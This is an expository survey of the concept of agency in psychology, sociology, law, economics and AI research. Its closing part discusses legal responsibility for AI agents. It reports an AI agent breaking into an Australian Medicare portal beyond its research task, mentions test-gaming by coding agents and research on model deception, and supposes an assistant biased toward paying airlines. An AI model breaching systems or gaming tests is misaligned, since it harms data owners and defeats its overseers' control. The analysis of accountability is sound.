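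In two of the failed replications, most people had not adjusted their behaviour at all, and the researchers suggested that their task created habits within a single day. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation: some people still wanted the food. Participants knew they wouldn't have to eat their winnings immediately, and some may have been saving them for later. In the new study too, the students who adjusted least were more likely to rate the devalued reward as still attractive. The correlation was modest (0.32), so this is unlikely to be the full explanation.

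If behaviour changes after devaluation, that is good evidence that it depended on the value of the result, but a lack of change is harder to interpret. The behaviour may be a habit, or the researcher may have failed to make the result worthless to the subject. The same problem would arise if the coding agent learned halfway through its work that the shop was about to scrap the basket page, but carried on repairing the page. The agent might be repeating a pattern regardless of the outcome, or it might be treating the programmer's request as still in force.

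### The feeling of control

When a woman presses a doorbell, she usually feels that she is the one pressing it and that she made it ring. Psychologists call this feeling the sense of agency, and it is not always accurate. In a 1999 experiment, Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley got people to think about a movement just before somebody else made it, and they tended to feel that they had caused it.

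Researchers can ask people how much control they felt, but the answers may reflect what people think must have happened. In *Voluntary action and conscious awareness* (2002), Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras looked for a less direct measure in people's sense of time. Nine volunteers watched a clock hand that went round once every 2.56 seconds. They pressed a key whenever they liked, and a tone sounded 250 milliseconds later. In separate blocks of trials, they reported where the hand had been when they pressed the key or when they heard the tone. For a baseline, they also judged the timing of a key press with no tone and a tone with no key press.

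For comparison, the researchers made the volunteers' hands twitch with a magnetic pulse over the part of the brain that controls movement, and again played the tone 250 milliseconds later. In another condition, they applied the pulse elsewhere on the head, where it made a click but caused no movement. The table shows how far the tone and the event before it shifted from their baselines.

| What came before the tone | Shift in the felt time of that event | Shift in the felt time of the tone |
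|---|---|---|
| Voluntary key press | 15 ms later | 46 ms earlier |
| Involuntary twitch | 27 ms earlier | 31 ms later |
| Click without movement | 7 ms earlier | 8 ms earlier |

When the volunteers pressed the key themselves, the press and the tone seemed 61 milliseconds closer together than the baseline judgements would predict. When the pulse moved their hands, the twitch and the tone seemed 58 milliseconds further apart. Haggard and colleagues called the first effect intentional binding and proposed that the brain has a specific mechanism that links intentional actions to their results. Many researchers have since used binding as an indirect measure of the sense of agency.

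The effect fades quickly as the delay between key press and tone grows. In a second experiment with 12 students, the tone seemed 97 milliseconds early when it followed the key press by 250 milliseconds, but only 11 milliseconds early when it followed by 650. When the delay varied unpredictably, the shift at 250 milliseconds fell to 32 milliseconds. Binding also depends on details that should have little to do with agency. Ivanof (2021) found in a doctoral thesis that the speed and size of the clock and the instructions about when to act all changed the amount of binding, so comparing figures from different laboratories is risky.

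A more basic dispute is whether binding has anything to do with intention. In the original experiment, the key press differed from the twitch both in being voluntary and in causing the tone, so either could explain the difference in felt time. Marc Buehner separated the two in 2012 by having a machine press the key in some trials, and found that people still felt the press and its result to be closer together. He concluded that binding comes from seeing one event as the cause of another. Keisuke Suzuki and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2019 using virtual reality. When the sights and timing were matched, binding was just as strong without any intentional movement.

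Other results favour the original interpretation. Kai Engbert and colleagues reported in 2008 that binding occurred when people moved a lever themselves, but not when the lever moved their hand or when they watched somebody else do it. Intention may well add to an effect that causation alone can produce. Even so, binding alone doesn't show that a person felt in control.

### Seeing agency in other things

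In a study published in 1944, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short silent film and asked them to write down what happened. In the film, a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. Only one student described the film almost entirely as moving shapes. Nearly all the others described living beings, mostly people, who chased, fought and hid from each other. Many viewers took the large triangle for a bully. The shapes had no faces or limbs, so the impression had to come from how they moved.

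In *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (1995), György Gergely and colleagues tested which features of movement have this effect. They relied on the fact that babies tend to look longer at things they don't expect. One-year-olds watched a small circle repeatedly jump over a barrier to reach a larger circle, until they lost interest. The researchers then removed the barrier. In some trials the small circle made the same jump. In others it went straight across, a path the babies had never seen it take.

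The babies looked longer at the familiar jump. They seemed to expect the circle to take the shortest available route to its goal, even though that meant a new movement. Another group, which had first watched the circle make the same jumps with no barrier in its path, showed no such expectation. Babies that young can apparently see something without a face or a body as an agent if it moves efficiently toward a goal. György Gergely and Gergely Csibra later argued that babies need only an idea of goals and obstacles to do this, and need not think of the circle as having beliefs.

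Like someone taking Dennett's intentional stance, the babies predicted what the circle would do by assuming it would act sensibly. But the circle had no goal, because the researchers had drawn its path. This is the clearest reason to distinguish attributing agency to something, which means treating it as an agent, from the question of whether it is one.

Adults also attribute different kinds of mind to different things. For *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007), Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner collected 2,399 completed online surveys. In each survey, respondents compared pairs of characters and judged which had more of one mental capacity, such as feeling pain or making plans. The 13 characters included a baby, a dog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. The researchers then looked for patterns in the ratings of 18 capacities.

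Two dimensions accounted for nearly all the variation. The first, which Gray and colleagues called "experience", explained 88% and covered capacities such as hunger, fear, pain and pleasure. The second, "agency", explained 8% and covered self-control, morality, memory, planning, communication, thought and the ability to recognise emotions. Respondents gave the baby a lot of experience and little agency, God a lot of agency and little experience, and the robot a moderate amount of agency and almost no experience. The more agency they saw in a character, the more they thought it would deserve punishment for causing a death, which suggests that these impressions could affect whom people blame when an AI system does harm.

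Ali Ladak and colleagues applied the same two dimensions to current AI systems in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), in which 975 people rated 26 entities. On average, people placed the AI systems between inanimate objects and ants in agency, and rated them low in experience. They rated ChatGPT about as capable of pleasure and pain as a rock. But they held a Tesla with self-driving software about as morally responsible for harm as a chimpanzee, so people can hold a machine responsible without thinking it has much of a mind.

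In another 2025 study, Clara Colombatto and colleagues had 410 people rate the mental capacities of a language model and then make decisions with its advice. People who thought it more intelligent, meaning able to reason and plan, took its advice more often. Those who thought it more capable of emotion and other experiences took its advice less often.

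## How do sociologists understand agency, and can machines have it?

Sociologists pay more attention to circumstances than psychologists do, who look for agency in a person's mind or behaviour, or in the impression that something makes on an observer. A labourer's daughter in 1850 and a banker's daughter today may have equally strong wills, but the banker's daughter can choose among far more lives. For a long time sociologists argued about how far people shape their circumstances and how far circumstances shape them, and they were thinking only of humans. Some now count objects as actors too, and others treat agency as a status that people grant to one another and could grant to a machine.

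### Structure and agency

Anthony Giddens (1984), in *The Constitution of Society*, tried to end the debate over structure and agency by denying that they are separate. An English speaker depends on a grammar that she didn't invent and can't change at will, but without it she could say very little. By speaking, she also unintentionally helps to keep English in existence. Giddens thought that all social structure works like this. He defined structure as the rules and resources that people draw on when they act, and held that their actions sustain those rules and resources. He called this the duality of structure.

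Giddens also disagreed with Anscombe and Davidson about what makes an event something a person did. Suppose a practical joker balances a cup on its saucer so that it will tip, and a guest picks it up and spills the coffee. The joker intended the spill and the guest didn't, but Giddens held that the guest spilled the coffee. Davidson would agree, because the guest picked up the cup on purpose. Giddens thought so because agency depends on capability, not intention. The guest could have acted differently, and the coffee would not have spilled without her.

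For Giddens, an agent must have some power to make a difference, and a person who lost all such power would stop being one. He thought very little power was enough. A woman who takes a badly paid job because the town has only one factory may say she had no choice, but she took it for a reason, which is not true when she blinks at something moving near her eyes. Giddens added that people in a dependent position nearly always have some means of influencing those above them.

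Margaret Archer objected that Giddens had merged structure and agency, which she thought sociologists need to keep apart. She called this mistake "central conflation". In the interview *Contributions to realist social theory* (Archer and Morgan, 2020), she explained that the idea came from comparing schools in England and France in the 1960s. English teachers could start changes themselves because their system was decentralised, while in France most changes had to go through national politics. Teachers in both countries worked in systems they had not created. Archer concluded that a structure always exists before the actions that change it, and that the changed structure appears only after those actions and then sets the conditions for the next round of action.

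Some of Archer's critics asked why structure should count as a cause if it works only through people. She replied that the wires running into her house don't explain by themselves why her lights work, because the lights also need a power station. *For "Central Conflation"* (Piiroinen, 2014) defends the view Archer attacked, on the ground that structure and agency depend on each other. Archer accepted that structures last only as long as people's activity sustains them, but she denied that the people now sustaining a structure are the ones who made it. This distinction matters for explaining why two countries' schools changed in different ways.

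Giddens was writing about people, who keep track of what they are doing and can usually explain it. Archer considered machines directly and argued that an AI system could in principle be a person, though she did not claim this of any system that existed in 2020. It would need what she called reflexivity, the ability to consider itself in relation to its social surroundings. It would also need concerns, because people in the same situation act differently when different things matter to them, and a body, though not necessarily a living one. To the objection that machines lack subjective feelings, she replied that nobody can compare their own toothache with another person's. That is a reason to doubt that we could detect such feelings in a machine, but it doesn't show that they are unnecessary for being a person.

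### Habit, imagination and judgement

In *What Is Agency?*, Emirbayer and Mische (1998) argued that most theorists had mistaken one part of agency for the whole. They thought Giddens had focused on habit, economists and the sociologists who followed them had focused on pursuing goals, and others had focused on deliberation. They defined agency as the way people engage with their surroundings through all three, sometimes preserving those surroundings and sometimes changing them.

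Suppose a warehouse worker's union has called a strike over night shifts. Her father was a union man, and she has never crossed a picket line. She is also used to turning up on time and staying out of trouble. Emirbayer and Mische call these patterns from the past, which a person reactivates usually without much thought, the iterational element of agency. She still has to choose between her habits, because one favors joining the strike and the other favors going to work.

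She also pictures what might happen. If the strike succeeds, she will have her evenings back. If it drags on, she may miss the rent in the third week, and her manager may hold the strike against her. This is the projective element, in which people imagine possible futures based on their hopes and fears.

On the morning of the strike, she hears that half her shift is going in to work and that strike pay will be lower than the union promised. She decides to join anyway and to cover the rent by working a few hours in her cousin's shop. Emirbayer and Mische call this the practical-evaluative element, which is judgement about what to do in the situation as it is.

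Emirbayer and Mische compare the three elements to the notes of a chord. All are present in every action, but one may be louder than the others. On an ordinary Monday, the worker goes in mainly out of habit, and this still counts as agency because applying a habit takes some attention and effort. The scheme helps describe how one action differs from another, or how a person's outlook changes when a routine breaks down. It is less useful for deciding what is an agent, since Emirbayer and Mische assume they are dealing with people.

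The coding agent that repaired the shop's website matches the three elements in outline. It drew on patterns from its training, worked towards a result that didn't exist yet, and changed its approach when a test failed. But Emirbayer and Mische connect imagining the future with hoping and fearing, and they locate the capacity for agency in a self that carries on an internal conversation. They admit that this makes even firms and states hard to fit into their account. The coding agent's match with the three elements doesn't show whether it has such a self.

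### Objects as actors

In *Where Are the Missing Masses?*, Bruno Latour (1992) argued that sociologists had left most of society's members out of their accounts. His example was a broken automatic door-closer, or "groom", in Paris. One freezing February day, a notice on the door read "The Groom Is On Strike, For God's Sake, Keep The Door Closed".

Latour's method was to ask what people would have to do if an object weren't there. Without hinges, anyone entering a building would have to knock a hole in the wall and then brick it up again. Hinges reduce this to a gentle push, but people forget to close the door behind them. The owners could try to train every visitor, pay a porter who may fall asleep, or fit a spring. Latour called this handing over of work "delegation". Objects also require certain behaviour from the people who use them, which he called "prescription". A strong spring slams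 the door, so visitors have to get through quickly and not follow each other too closely. Regular users learn to do this, but the door can hit strangers in the nose.

Latour and his colleagues developed this way of thinking into actor-network theory, in which an actor is anything that makes a difference to what happens. A robot vacuum cleaner is an actor because somebody would have to sweep without it, and because its owners have to pick up their socks and cables before it starts. A rug that it gets stuck on is an actor too. This definition is nearly as broad as the chemist's use of "agent", and it can't be used to decide whether the vacuum is more like a person than the rug is. Latour made it broad because he wanted researchers to begin with everything that affects an outcome, instead of deciding in advance that only humans matter.

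As Timaite and Castelle recount in *Agents without Agency* (2025), the sociologist Monica Casper argued in 1994 that deciding who or what counts as an agent is political, and that crediting objects with agency can draw attention away from the people in charge. If a warehouse installs scheduling software and a worker loses ten hours of work a week, her manager may tell her that the system did it. That is true in Latour's terms, but it leaves out whoever chose the software and its settings.

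Latour replied to such critics that sociologists need to explain power, so they can't simply use it as the explanation. A manager is no stronger than the people he manages. His authority outlasts any one conversation because locks, contracts and payroll records keep working in his absence. Baboons have no such equipment, so they have to keep renewing their social positions face to face. On this view, the scheduling software belongs in the explanation because it helps the manager control the worker. Latour also wrote that objects take on the preferences of the engineers who made them, so studying the object should lead back to the engineers. Later researchers have used the approach to study plainly political subjects, including racial profiling and wheelchair activism, which are both covered in *The Routledge Companion to Actor-Network Theory*.

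This is a good answer to the charge that the theory ignores power, but it is weaker on accountability. A list of everything that contributed to the worker's lost hours would include the manager, the software, the company that sold it and the electricity supply. To decide who owes her an explanation, we need a reason to treat some of these differently, and the definition of an actor doesn't give us one.

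### Agency as a social status

Laura Ahearn, a linguistic anthropologist, wrote in 2001 that agency "is not a quantity that can be measured", and doubted that it was useful to describe anyone as having more, less or none of it. She wanted researchers to study how particular cultures understand and assign agency. Timaite and Castelle trace this interest partly to grammar. In some languages, speakers add a marker to "the boy" in "the boy threw the rock" but not in "the boy fell". In Samoan, such markers can give an anthropologist evidence of whom speakers see as responsible for an event. English speakers can more easily leave responsibility unstated, by saying that a window "got broken".

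Anicker, Flaßhoff and Marcinkowski (2024), in *The Matrix of AI Agency*, apply a similar idea to machines. They argue that agency is a social status, "a socially granted license to issue actions", and not an inherent quality of a system. A football referee and a spectator can blow identical whistles, but only the referee's whistle stops the game, because the players and the league have given the referee that authority.

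Machines can acquire this kind of standing. Tennis tournaments used to rely on line judges and consulted a camera system only when a player challenged a call. Many have since replaced the judges with the system. The cameras do much the same work as before, but now when the system calls a ball out, the point is over. Anicker and colleagues suggest asking when and why people begin to treat a machine this way. In an experiment by two of them, some participants came to see ChatGPT as an agent and others didn't.

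Unlike the other accounts, the status view can explain how the same behaviour counts as an action in one setting and not in another. It has more trouble explaining how people can be mistaken about who or what is an agent. Most people who watch a film of moving triangles see bullies and victims, and we want to be able to say they are wrong. Societies have also refused standing to people who were obviously agents. Enslaved people planned escapes and deliberately worked slowly under laws that treated them as property. A defender of the status view could reply that enslaved people recognised one another as agents, and that owners who punished them were also holding them answerable. But it seems more natural to say that they could act all along and that the law was wrong about them.

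The status view also leaves open who can grant agency. Anicker and colleagues write that not everything can, so those who grant it must already have some special standing. Barandiaran and colleagues rejected observer-drawn boundaries because each observer would need another observer. The status view might avoid that regress by treating recognition as mutual, just as money has value because people accept it from each other. It would still need to explain why people could start this practice and thermostats couldn't, probably by pointing to abilities that thermostats lack.

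### What AI researchers leave out

Timaite and Castelle used the status view to examine how AI researchers have written about agency since the mid-1990s. They searched Google Scholar for phrases such as "language agent", read the most cited papers, and followed the citations backwards to earlier definitions and forwards to later uses. From these they selected a few definitions they considered typical.

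They then compared each definition with a grid based on the work of the anthropologists Nick Enfield and Paul Kockelman, who divide agency into flexibility and accountability. Flexibility covers what an agent can do, and accountability covers how others respond to it. Timaite and Castelle also recorded whether a definition located agency in an individual or spread it across several people and things. They published the results for six definitions from 1993 to 1997:

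| Element | What it means | Definitions that include it |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Determining whether a behaviour occurs | 6 of 6 |
| Composition | Designing behaviour to achieve something | 6 of 6 |
| Anticipation | Foreseeing how others will react | 1 of 6 |
| Evaluation | Receiving praise or blame, and giving reasons | 0 of 6 |
| Entitlement | Having a right to act | 0 of 6 |
| Obligation | Having a duty to act | 1 of 6 |

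Cristiano Castelfranchi was the exception in both cases. He studied systems made up of many programs and expected an agent to return a favour. His was also the only definition that Timaite and Castelle did not classify as purely individual.

The pattern is clear, but it comes from a handful of definitions that two people chose and scored, and another reader might have scored some differently. Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings, for instance, required an agent to have "social ability", but their definition received no credit for anticipation. Engineers also understandably left out praise and blame, since they were trying to build software that worked. The omission matters more now that companies sell such software to people who may have to live with its mistakes.

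Timaite and Castelle find a different problem in recent research on whether language models deceive people. In some experiments, researchers tell the model that it wants to achieve something, then study how it pursues that goal. Timaite and Castelle argue that these researchers have treated the model as an agent before the experiment begins, so they can hardly claim to have discovered that it is one. This criticism is fair when the experiment supplies the goal, but it has less force when a system does something that its instructions neither request nor suggest.

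They also rely on Kockelman's argument that a language model has contact only with words, not with the things they refer to. They acknowledge in a note that Kockelman was discussing models without outside software. The coding agent differs because it changed a real file and received the results of real tests.

Timaite and Castelle suspect that talk of "agentic" AI is convenient for companies, which could blame a model for harm they caused. They don't show that companies have done this. They want public authorities to license AI agents for limited purposes, as California has done with driverless cars, and California has also withdrawn that permission. They suggest that people who use AI agents ask whether they would blame one for a failure, trust its account of its reasons, or give it a present and expect one back. Because such questions still sounded absurd, they predicted that 2025 would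 not be "the year of the AI agent". Agents have become much more capable since then, but the question about presents sounds as odd as it did before.

### Can agency increase?

Timaite and Castelle go further than Ahearn and argue that it makes no sense to say the agency of AI systems is increasing, because agency is a relation between a system and the people around it, not a property inside the system. But relations can have quantities. For example, a debt exists only between a borrower and a lender, but it has an exact amount.

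Some of what AI researchers mean by "increasing agency" is easy to measure. For example, the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed without human intervention doubled between March and October 2026. In the terms used here, this shows greater autonomy, whether or not the agents had also become more capable. Calling it agency is a loose use of the word, but it still makes sense.

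Timaite and Castelle also accept that people increasingly attribute agency to AI systems. If agency consists in what people attribute, as they argue, then it has increased in at least one sense. They could answer that counting the people who treat a system as an agent doesn't measure anything in the system. That is right, but it is an objection to locating agency in the system, as some researchers do, and doesn't show that agency can't grow.

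Sociologists' emphasis on relations helps with interpreting measurements of how long a coding agent works without interruption. That time depends partly on the agent's abilities and partly on what its users permit. If a manager requires approval for every command, the same agent's uninterrupted runs will shrink from an hour to a few seconds. A longer run may therefore mean that the software has improved, that people trust it more, or that they have stopped paying attention.

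Social standing is harder to put on a single scale because it consists of separate permissions and duties that can change independently. A company may let a coding agent work all night but still require a programmer to approve every change and answer for any damage. The tennis system, by contrast, can do only one narrow job, but the players have to accept its decision.

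## What does it mean to act for someone else, and who answers for the result?

When a purchasing manager orders 200 chairs for a hotel, the hotel, not the manager, owes the money. Lawyers and economists call her an agent and the hotel her principal. Lawyers mainly want to know when an agent's acts count as the principal's, while economists want to know why an agent might serve a principal badly. Both questions now come up about software.

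### Agency in law

US courts often rely on the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), which summarises rules that judges developed case by case. Agency arises when two people agree that one of them, the agent, will act on behalf of the other, the principal, and under the principal's control. The relationship is fiduciary, meaning the agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit. DeMott and Tan (2025) describe agency in US and English law in much the same way, and add that the agent can change the principal's legal position, for example by making a contract.

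That power depends on authority. Suppose the hotel's owner tells the manager to spend no more than £5,000 on any one order. She has actual authority to place an order for £4,000, but not one for £9,000, because actual authority covers only what she reasonably believes the owner wants her to do, based on what he has told her. But if the owner introduced her to the supplier as the person who handles purchases, and never mentioned a limit, the hotel may have to pay the £9,000 anyway. The manager has apparent authority in that case, because the owner's words or actions led the supplier to reasonably believe she could place the order. She couldn't have created that authority merely by claiming to be in charge.

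Apparent authority protects people who deal with agents in good faith. It can continue after the manager resigns if the supplier has no reason to know she has left. The owner has some protection too, since an agent has a duty to stay within her actual authority, and he can try to recover the loss from the manager if she exceeds hers.

### Why software is not a legal agent

Only a person can be an agent in this sense. Companies count as persons, but the Restatement's commentary treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. This has little to do with intelligence, so a program can't be an agent however well it drafts contracts. A fifteen-year-old can make a binding contract for his employer, even though his own contracts would not normally bind him, and a company can be an agent although it has no mind apart from its staff.

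Legal status matters because the law requires things of an agent that a program can't meet. *AI Agents are not ready* argues that AI agents cannot fulfil the duties of loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience, and that the threat of liability cannot deter them. It is also unclear who the principal would be, because the company that trained the model, the company that hosts it, the application developer and the user all shape what the system does.

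Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every US state has adopted, two programs can form a contract between their users even if no human looked at the terms. The act calls such a program an "electronic agent", but its official commentary treats the program as a tool. Under a federal law passed in 2000, the program's action must also be legally attributable to the person it would bind. If a traveller's software assistant books a room through a hotel's reservation program, the contract is therefore between the traveller and the hotel.

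If the assistant books ten rooms instead of one, the traveller may be worse off than the hotel's owner was with his manager. The owner could try to recover his loss from the manager, but the assistant is a program and has no money to repay the traveller. The 1999 act lets people cancel some mistakes they make when dealing with someone else's program, such as typing 10 instead of 1 on a website that offers no chance to correct it. It is much less clear that the act covers a mistake by the traveller's own assistant.

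Some scholars would treat capable programs as legal agents so that courts could use the existing rules on authority. A traveller might then escape an absurd booking if the program had exceeded a clear limit and the hotel should have questioned the request. One objection is that people could avoid responsibility by blaming their software. Air Canada tried something like this in 2024, after its website chatbot gave a customer wrong advice about bereavement fares. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay.

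*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) draws a more limited lesson from agency law. Computer scientists and lawyers both know that instructions never cover everything, and both have ways to keep an agent doing what the principal wants. But computer scientists have thought less about loyalty and third parties, such as the hotel that has kept ten rooms empty.

### Agency in economics

Economists use "agency" for a wider range of relationships. In *Theory of the Firm* (1976), Michael Jensen and William Meckling defined an agency relationship as one in which a principal engages someone to perform a service and delegates some decisions to them. If both look after their own interests, the choice that is best for the agent may not be best for the principal. The principal may not notice, because the agent usually knows more about the work.

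Suppose an estate agent is selling a house for a commission of 2%, and a buyer offers £300,000. She knows that two more months of viewings would bring in £312,000 but cost her £600 in time and advertising. The owner doesn't know this, and waiting would cost him nothing.

| | Sell now for £300,000 | Wait and sell for £312,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's commission | £6,000 | £6,240 |
| Agent's extra costs | £0 | £600 |
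| What the agent keeps | £6,000 | £5,640 |
| What the owner keeps | £294,000 | £305,760 |

The agent is £360 better off if she recommends the first offer, but the owner loses £11,760 by accepting it. She doesn't have to lie, since £300,000 may sound like a good price.

The owner could change the agent's incentives by promising her 10%, instead of 2%, of anything above £300,000. If she waited, she would keep £6,600 and he would keep £304,800, so both would do better than from a quick sale. He would still have £960 less than if she had waited on the ordinary commission. Jensen and Meckling called such losses agency costs, and included in them what principals spend on checking their agents. The owner also has to decide where the bonus starts without knowing what the house could fetch, which is why he needed the agent.

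A lawyer would add that recommending the quick sale for this reason breaches the agent's duty of loyalty. The economic model includes no such duty and just predicts what she will do if she cares only about money.

A coding agent doesn't earn a commission, but its training can create a similar gap between what it does and what its user wants. If its developers rewarded it for passing tests, it may pass them in a way that leaves the website broken, and a programmer who hasn't read the code may not notice. The company behind an assistant can also have interests of its own. An assistant that books flights might favour an airline that pays its maker, even if the program itself has no interests.

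Kolt (2026) applies both the economic theory and the law of agency to AI agents. The paper doubts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work well on systems that make decisions people can't interpret, at a speed and scale no human agent could match. Monitoring is easier with software in one way, because a company can record every command its agent runs, but somebody still has to examine the records.

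### Acting for another and acting on one's own

An agent acts for someone else if it acts under that person's authority and for their benefit. It acts on its own, as engineers use the phrase, if it chooses its steps without outside direction. An estate agent does both, because she works for the owner but decides which viewings to arrange. People hire agents largely to avoid making such decisions, so an agent who asked about every detail would not be worth hiring.

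Descriptions of AI agents usually combine acting autonomously with acting for someone else. Desai (2026), who sets a computer-science definition beside the Restatement's, describes AI agents as software that can "act autonomously to carry out a user's instructions". This definition covers both how the software works and whom it works for. When something goes wrong, a user can stress the software's autonomy, while a critic can stress the user's instructions.

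The law has long dealt with this problem in human employees. Under the Restatement, an employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their employment. That includes a courier who speeds to deliver a parcel on time, but not one who borrows the van to burgle a house, because he is following an independent course of conduct that he doesn't intend to serve any purpose of his employer's. This test is hard to apply to software because it depends on what the employee intended.

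### Whom people blame

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) tested how people divide responsibility between an AI system and the humans involved. In five online studies, British and American participants read a story in which an AI system hacked hundreds of bank accounts and caused millions of dollars in losses. They rated each party from 0 to 100 on questions including how much it had caused the losses and how much it was to blame.

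In the first study, 50 people read that a user had asked the AI to "generate money quickly" and that the AI had thought of the hacking itself. On average, they rated the AI 80 for causation and the user 42. The effect size, which is the average gap between each participant's two ratings divided by the standard deviation of those gaps, was 0.78. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

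For the second study, Carro and Lagnado recruited 159 people and varied who had made the decisions. Each group read one version of the story:

| Who decided | Causation: AI | Causation: user | Effect size | Blame: AI | Blame: user | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User chose the goal and the hacking | 62 | 82 | 0.52 | 47 | 87 | 0.96 |
| User chose the goal, AI chose the hacking | 80 | 51 | 0.69 | 74 | 50 | 0.48 |
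| AI chose the goal and the hacking | 78 | 48 | 0.58 | 73 | 49 | 0.44 |

Participants held the AI more responsible when it had chosen the means, but letting it choose the goal as well made no significant difference to the causal ratings. They also blamed the user a good deal in the last version, where he had only told the AI about his political projects and his hope of raising money for a campaign.

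People judged humans more harshly than machines for the same conduct. In the third study, which had 160 participants, the AI gave the instructions and a human did the hacking. When the AI had ordered the hack, participants still rated the human as more of a cause than the AI (83 against 57, an effect size of 0.67). When the AI had asked only for money and the human had thought of the hacking, the human scored over 90 for both causation and blame, while the AI scored under 30. The effect size for blame was 1.80.

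The fourth study, also with 160 recruits, added the system's developer, who had either ignored a warning from safety tests or failed to run them. Participants saw the developer as a major cause in both versions. When the user had asked only for money, they rated the developer about as highly as the AI that did the hacking. Adding the developer lowered the ratings of the user relative to the second study but barely changed those of the AI. Carro and Lagnado take this as evidence against a "responsibility gap", in which nobody answers for what an autonomous system does.

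In the last study, another 160 recruits read about an AI system with two parts, a language model that planned and a tool that carried out the plan. When the user had asked only for money, participants gave the tool 78 for causation, the model 69 and the user 25. The user's score was about half what it had been when the AI was a single system. A company that describes its product as a chain of components might therefore make its users look less responsible without changing what the product does.

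The wording of the stories probably influenced these results. When the AI chose the hacking, the story said that it "took the initiative" and had decided "autonomously", which comes close to telling readers to hold the AI responsible. After a real incident, people argue about whether such words are accurate.

### The Medicare portal breach

During a test in June 2026, OpenAI asked an unreleased agent to research medical spending. The agent broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, which administers Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent retrieved both public and non-public data, although OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records.

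The Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent* described the model as acting "of its own volition". OpenAI put it more cautiously, telling reporters that its models had taken "actions we did not intend". In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), Dana McKay of RMIT University called it "a bit disingenuous" to label the agent misaligned, since developers program these models to overcome obstacles. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales wanted Australia to prosecute the company and hold its officers accountable. He said OpenAI could have prevented the breach by disconnecting the computer from the internet.

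Intent would be hard to prove in a prosecution. Blaine Hattie, a lawyer, told Information Age that an AI agent has no legal personality and so cannot have intent or knowledge. Prosecutors would have to prove that the company had whatever intent or knowledge the offence requires, which is very difficult if the agent did something nobody directed or foresaw. American lawyers see a similar difficulty in US law, as Tucker (2026) reports in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*. One of them, Jack Nelson, compared the companies to a tiger's owner who doesn't intend an attack but is responsible for leaving the cage unlocked.

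If OpenAI had sent a human researcher to find the same figures and he had broken into the portal to get them, prosecutors could have charged him. Under the Restatement's rule, a US court might also have held OpenAI liable for the damage, because he was doing the work the company had given him. Prosecutors can't charge software, so the case against the company has to rest on what its people did or failed to do.

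Stone (2026), in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*, focuses on what OpenAI did after the breach. The company took 54 days to discover it and another 30 to tell the government, by emailing a public inbox, although it had staff and lobbyists in Australia who knew whom to call. The argument doesn't depend on whether the agent acted on its own, because people decided when and how to send the email. Stone also argues that OpenAI should bear the cost of the investigation, a cost officials could not estimate.

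OpenAI accepted much of this criticism. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary committee in October and said the models had accessed government websites "in ways they were not directed to", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026). Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that Kwon also agreed the breach might never have come to light without the company's email. By then OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day searching about 50 petabytes of records for similar incidents, which supports Kolt's doubts about monitoring at this scale.

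In October the government was still considering whether the breach had broken Australian law. In November it accepted 18 recommendations from an official review. The recommendations include considering mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents and options for a "failure to prevent" offence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Australia has had such an offence for foreign bribery since 2024. A company commits it if someone working on its behalf pays a bribe, unless the company had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the company intended anything. A similar offence for AI would avoid the problem that Hattie described.

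Officials called the agent "rogue", but they still demanded answers from OpenAI. That is some evidence against the sociologists' worry that talk of machine agency draws attention away from the people in charge. But it was easy to know whom to ask in this case, because OpenAI had built the agent, set its task and run it. With many commercial agents, a customer sets the task, one company sells the agent and another trained the model. A law against failing to prevent harm would have to specify which of them should have prevented it.

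## How did AI researchers define an agent before language models?

Lawyers and economists define an agent by whom it works for. AI researchers have mostly set that aside and asked what a program has to do to count as an agent. In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser (1996) argued that we first need to know what acting is, because someone who acts in place of another person still acts.

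Researchers' definitions of an agent ranged from ones that cover nearly all software to ones that require beliefs and intentions. A payroll program is a useful test of these definitions. Once a month someone runs it, and it reads the hours each employee worked, prints the payslips and stops. Few people would call it an agent, but some of the definitions make it hard to explain why it isn't one.

### Actors that exchange messages

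*A Universal Modular ACTOR Formalism for Artificial Intelligence* (Hewitt, Bishop and Steiger, 1973) proposed describing all computation as messages between "actors". It describes an actor as an active agent that "plays a role on cue according to a script". *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) traces the use of "agent" in AI back to this paper.

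In *Actor Model of Computation*, Hewitt (2010) says that an actor can do three things when it receives a message: send messages to actors whose addresses it has, create new actors, and determine how it will handle the next message. For example, a bank account holding €6 can be an actor. If it receives a request to withdraw €1, it pays out the money and handles the next request with a balance of €5. If it receives a request to withdraw €10, it replies with an error.

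Hewitt and colleagues counted numbers and lists as actors, and Hewitt later wrote that it is hard to find a physical computing system that actors cannot model, so the payroll program easily qualifies. This breadth suited their aim, which was to find a single way to describe systems in which many things happen at once, rather than to pick out a special kind of program. They also gave every actor an "intention", meaning a contract about the conditions a message must meet. The bank account's intention might be that every withdrawal is a positive sum.

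### Weak and strong agency

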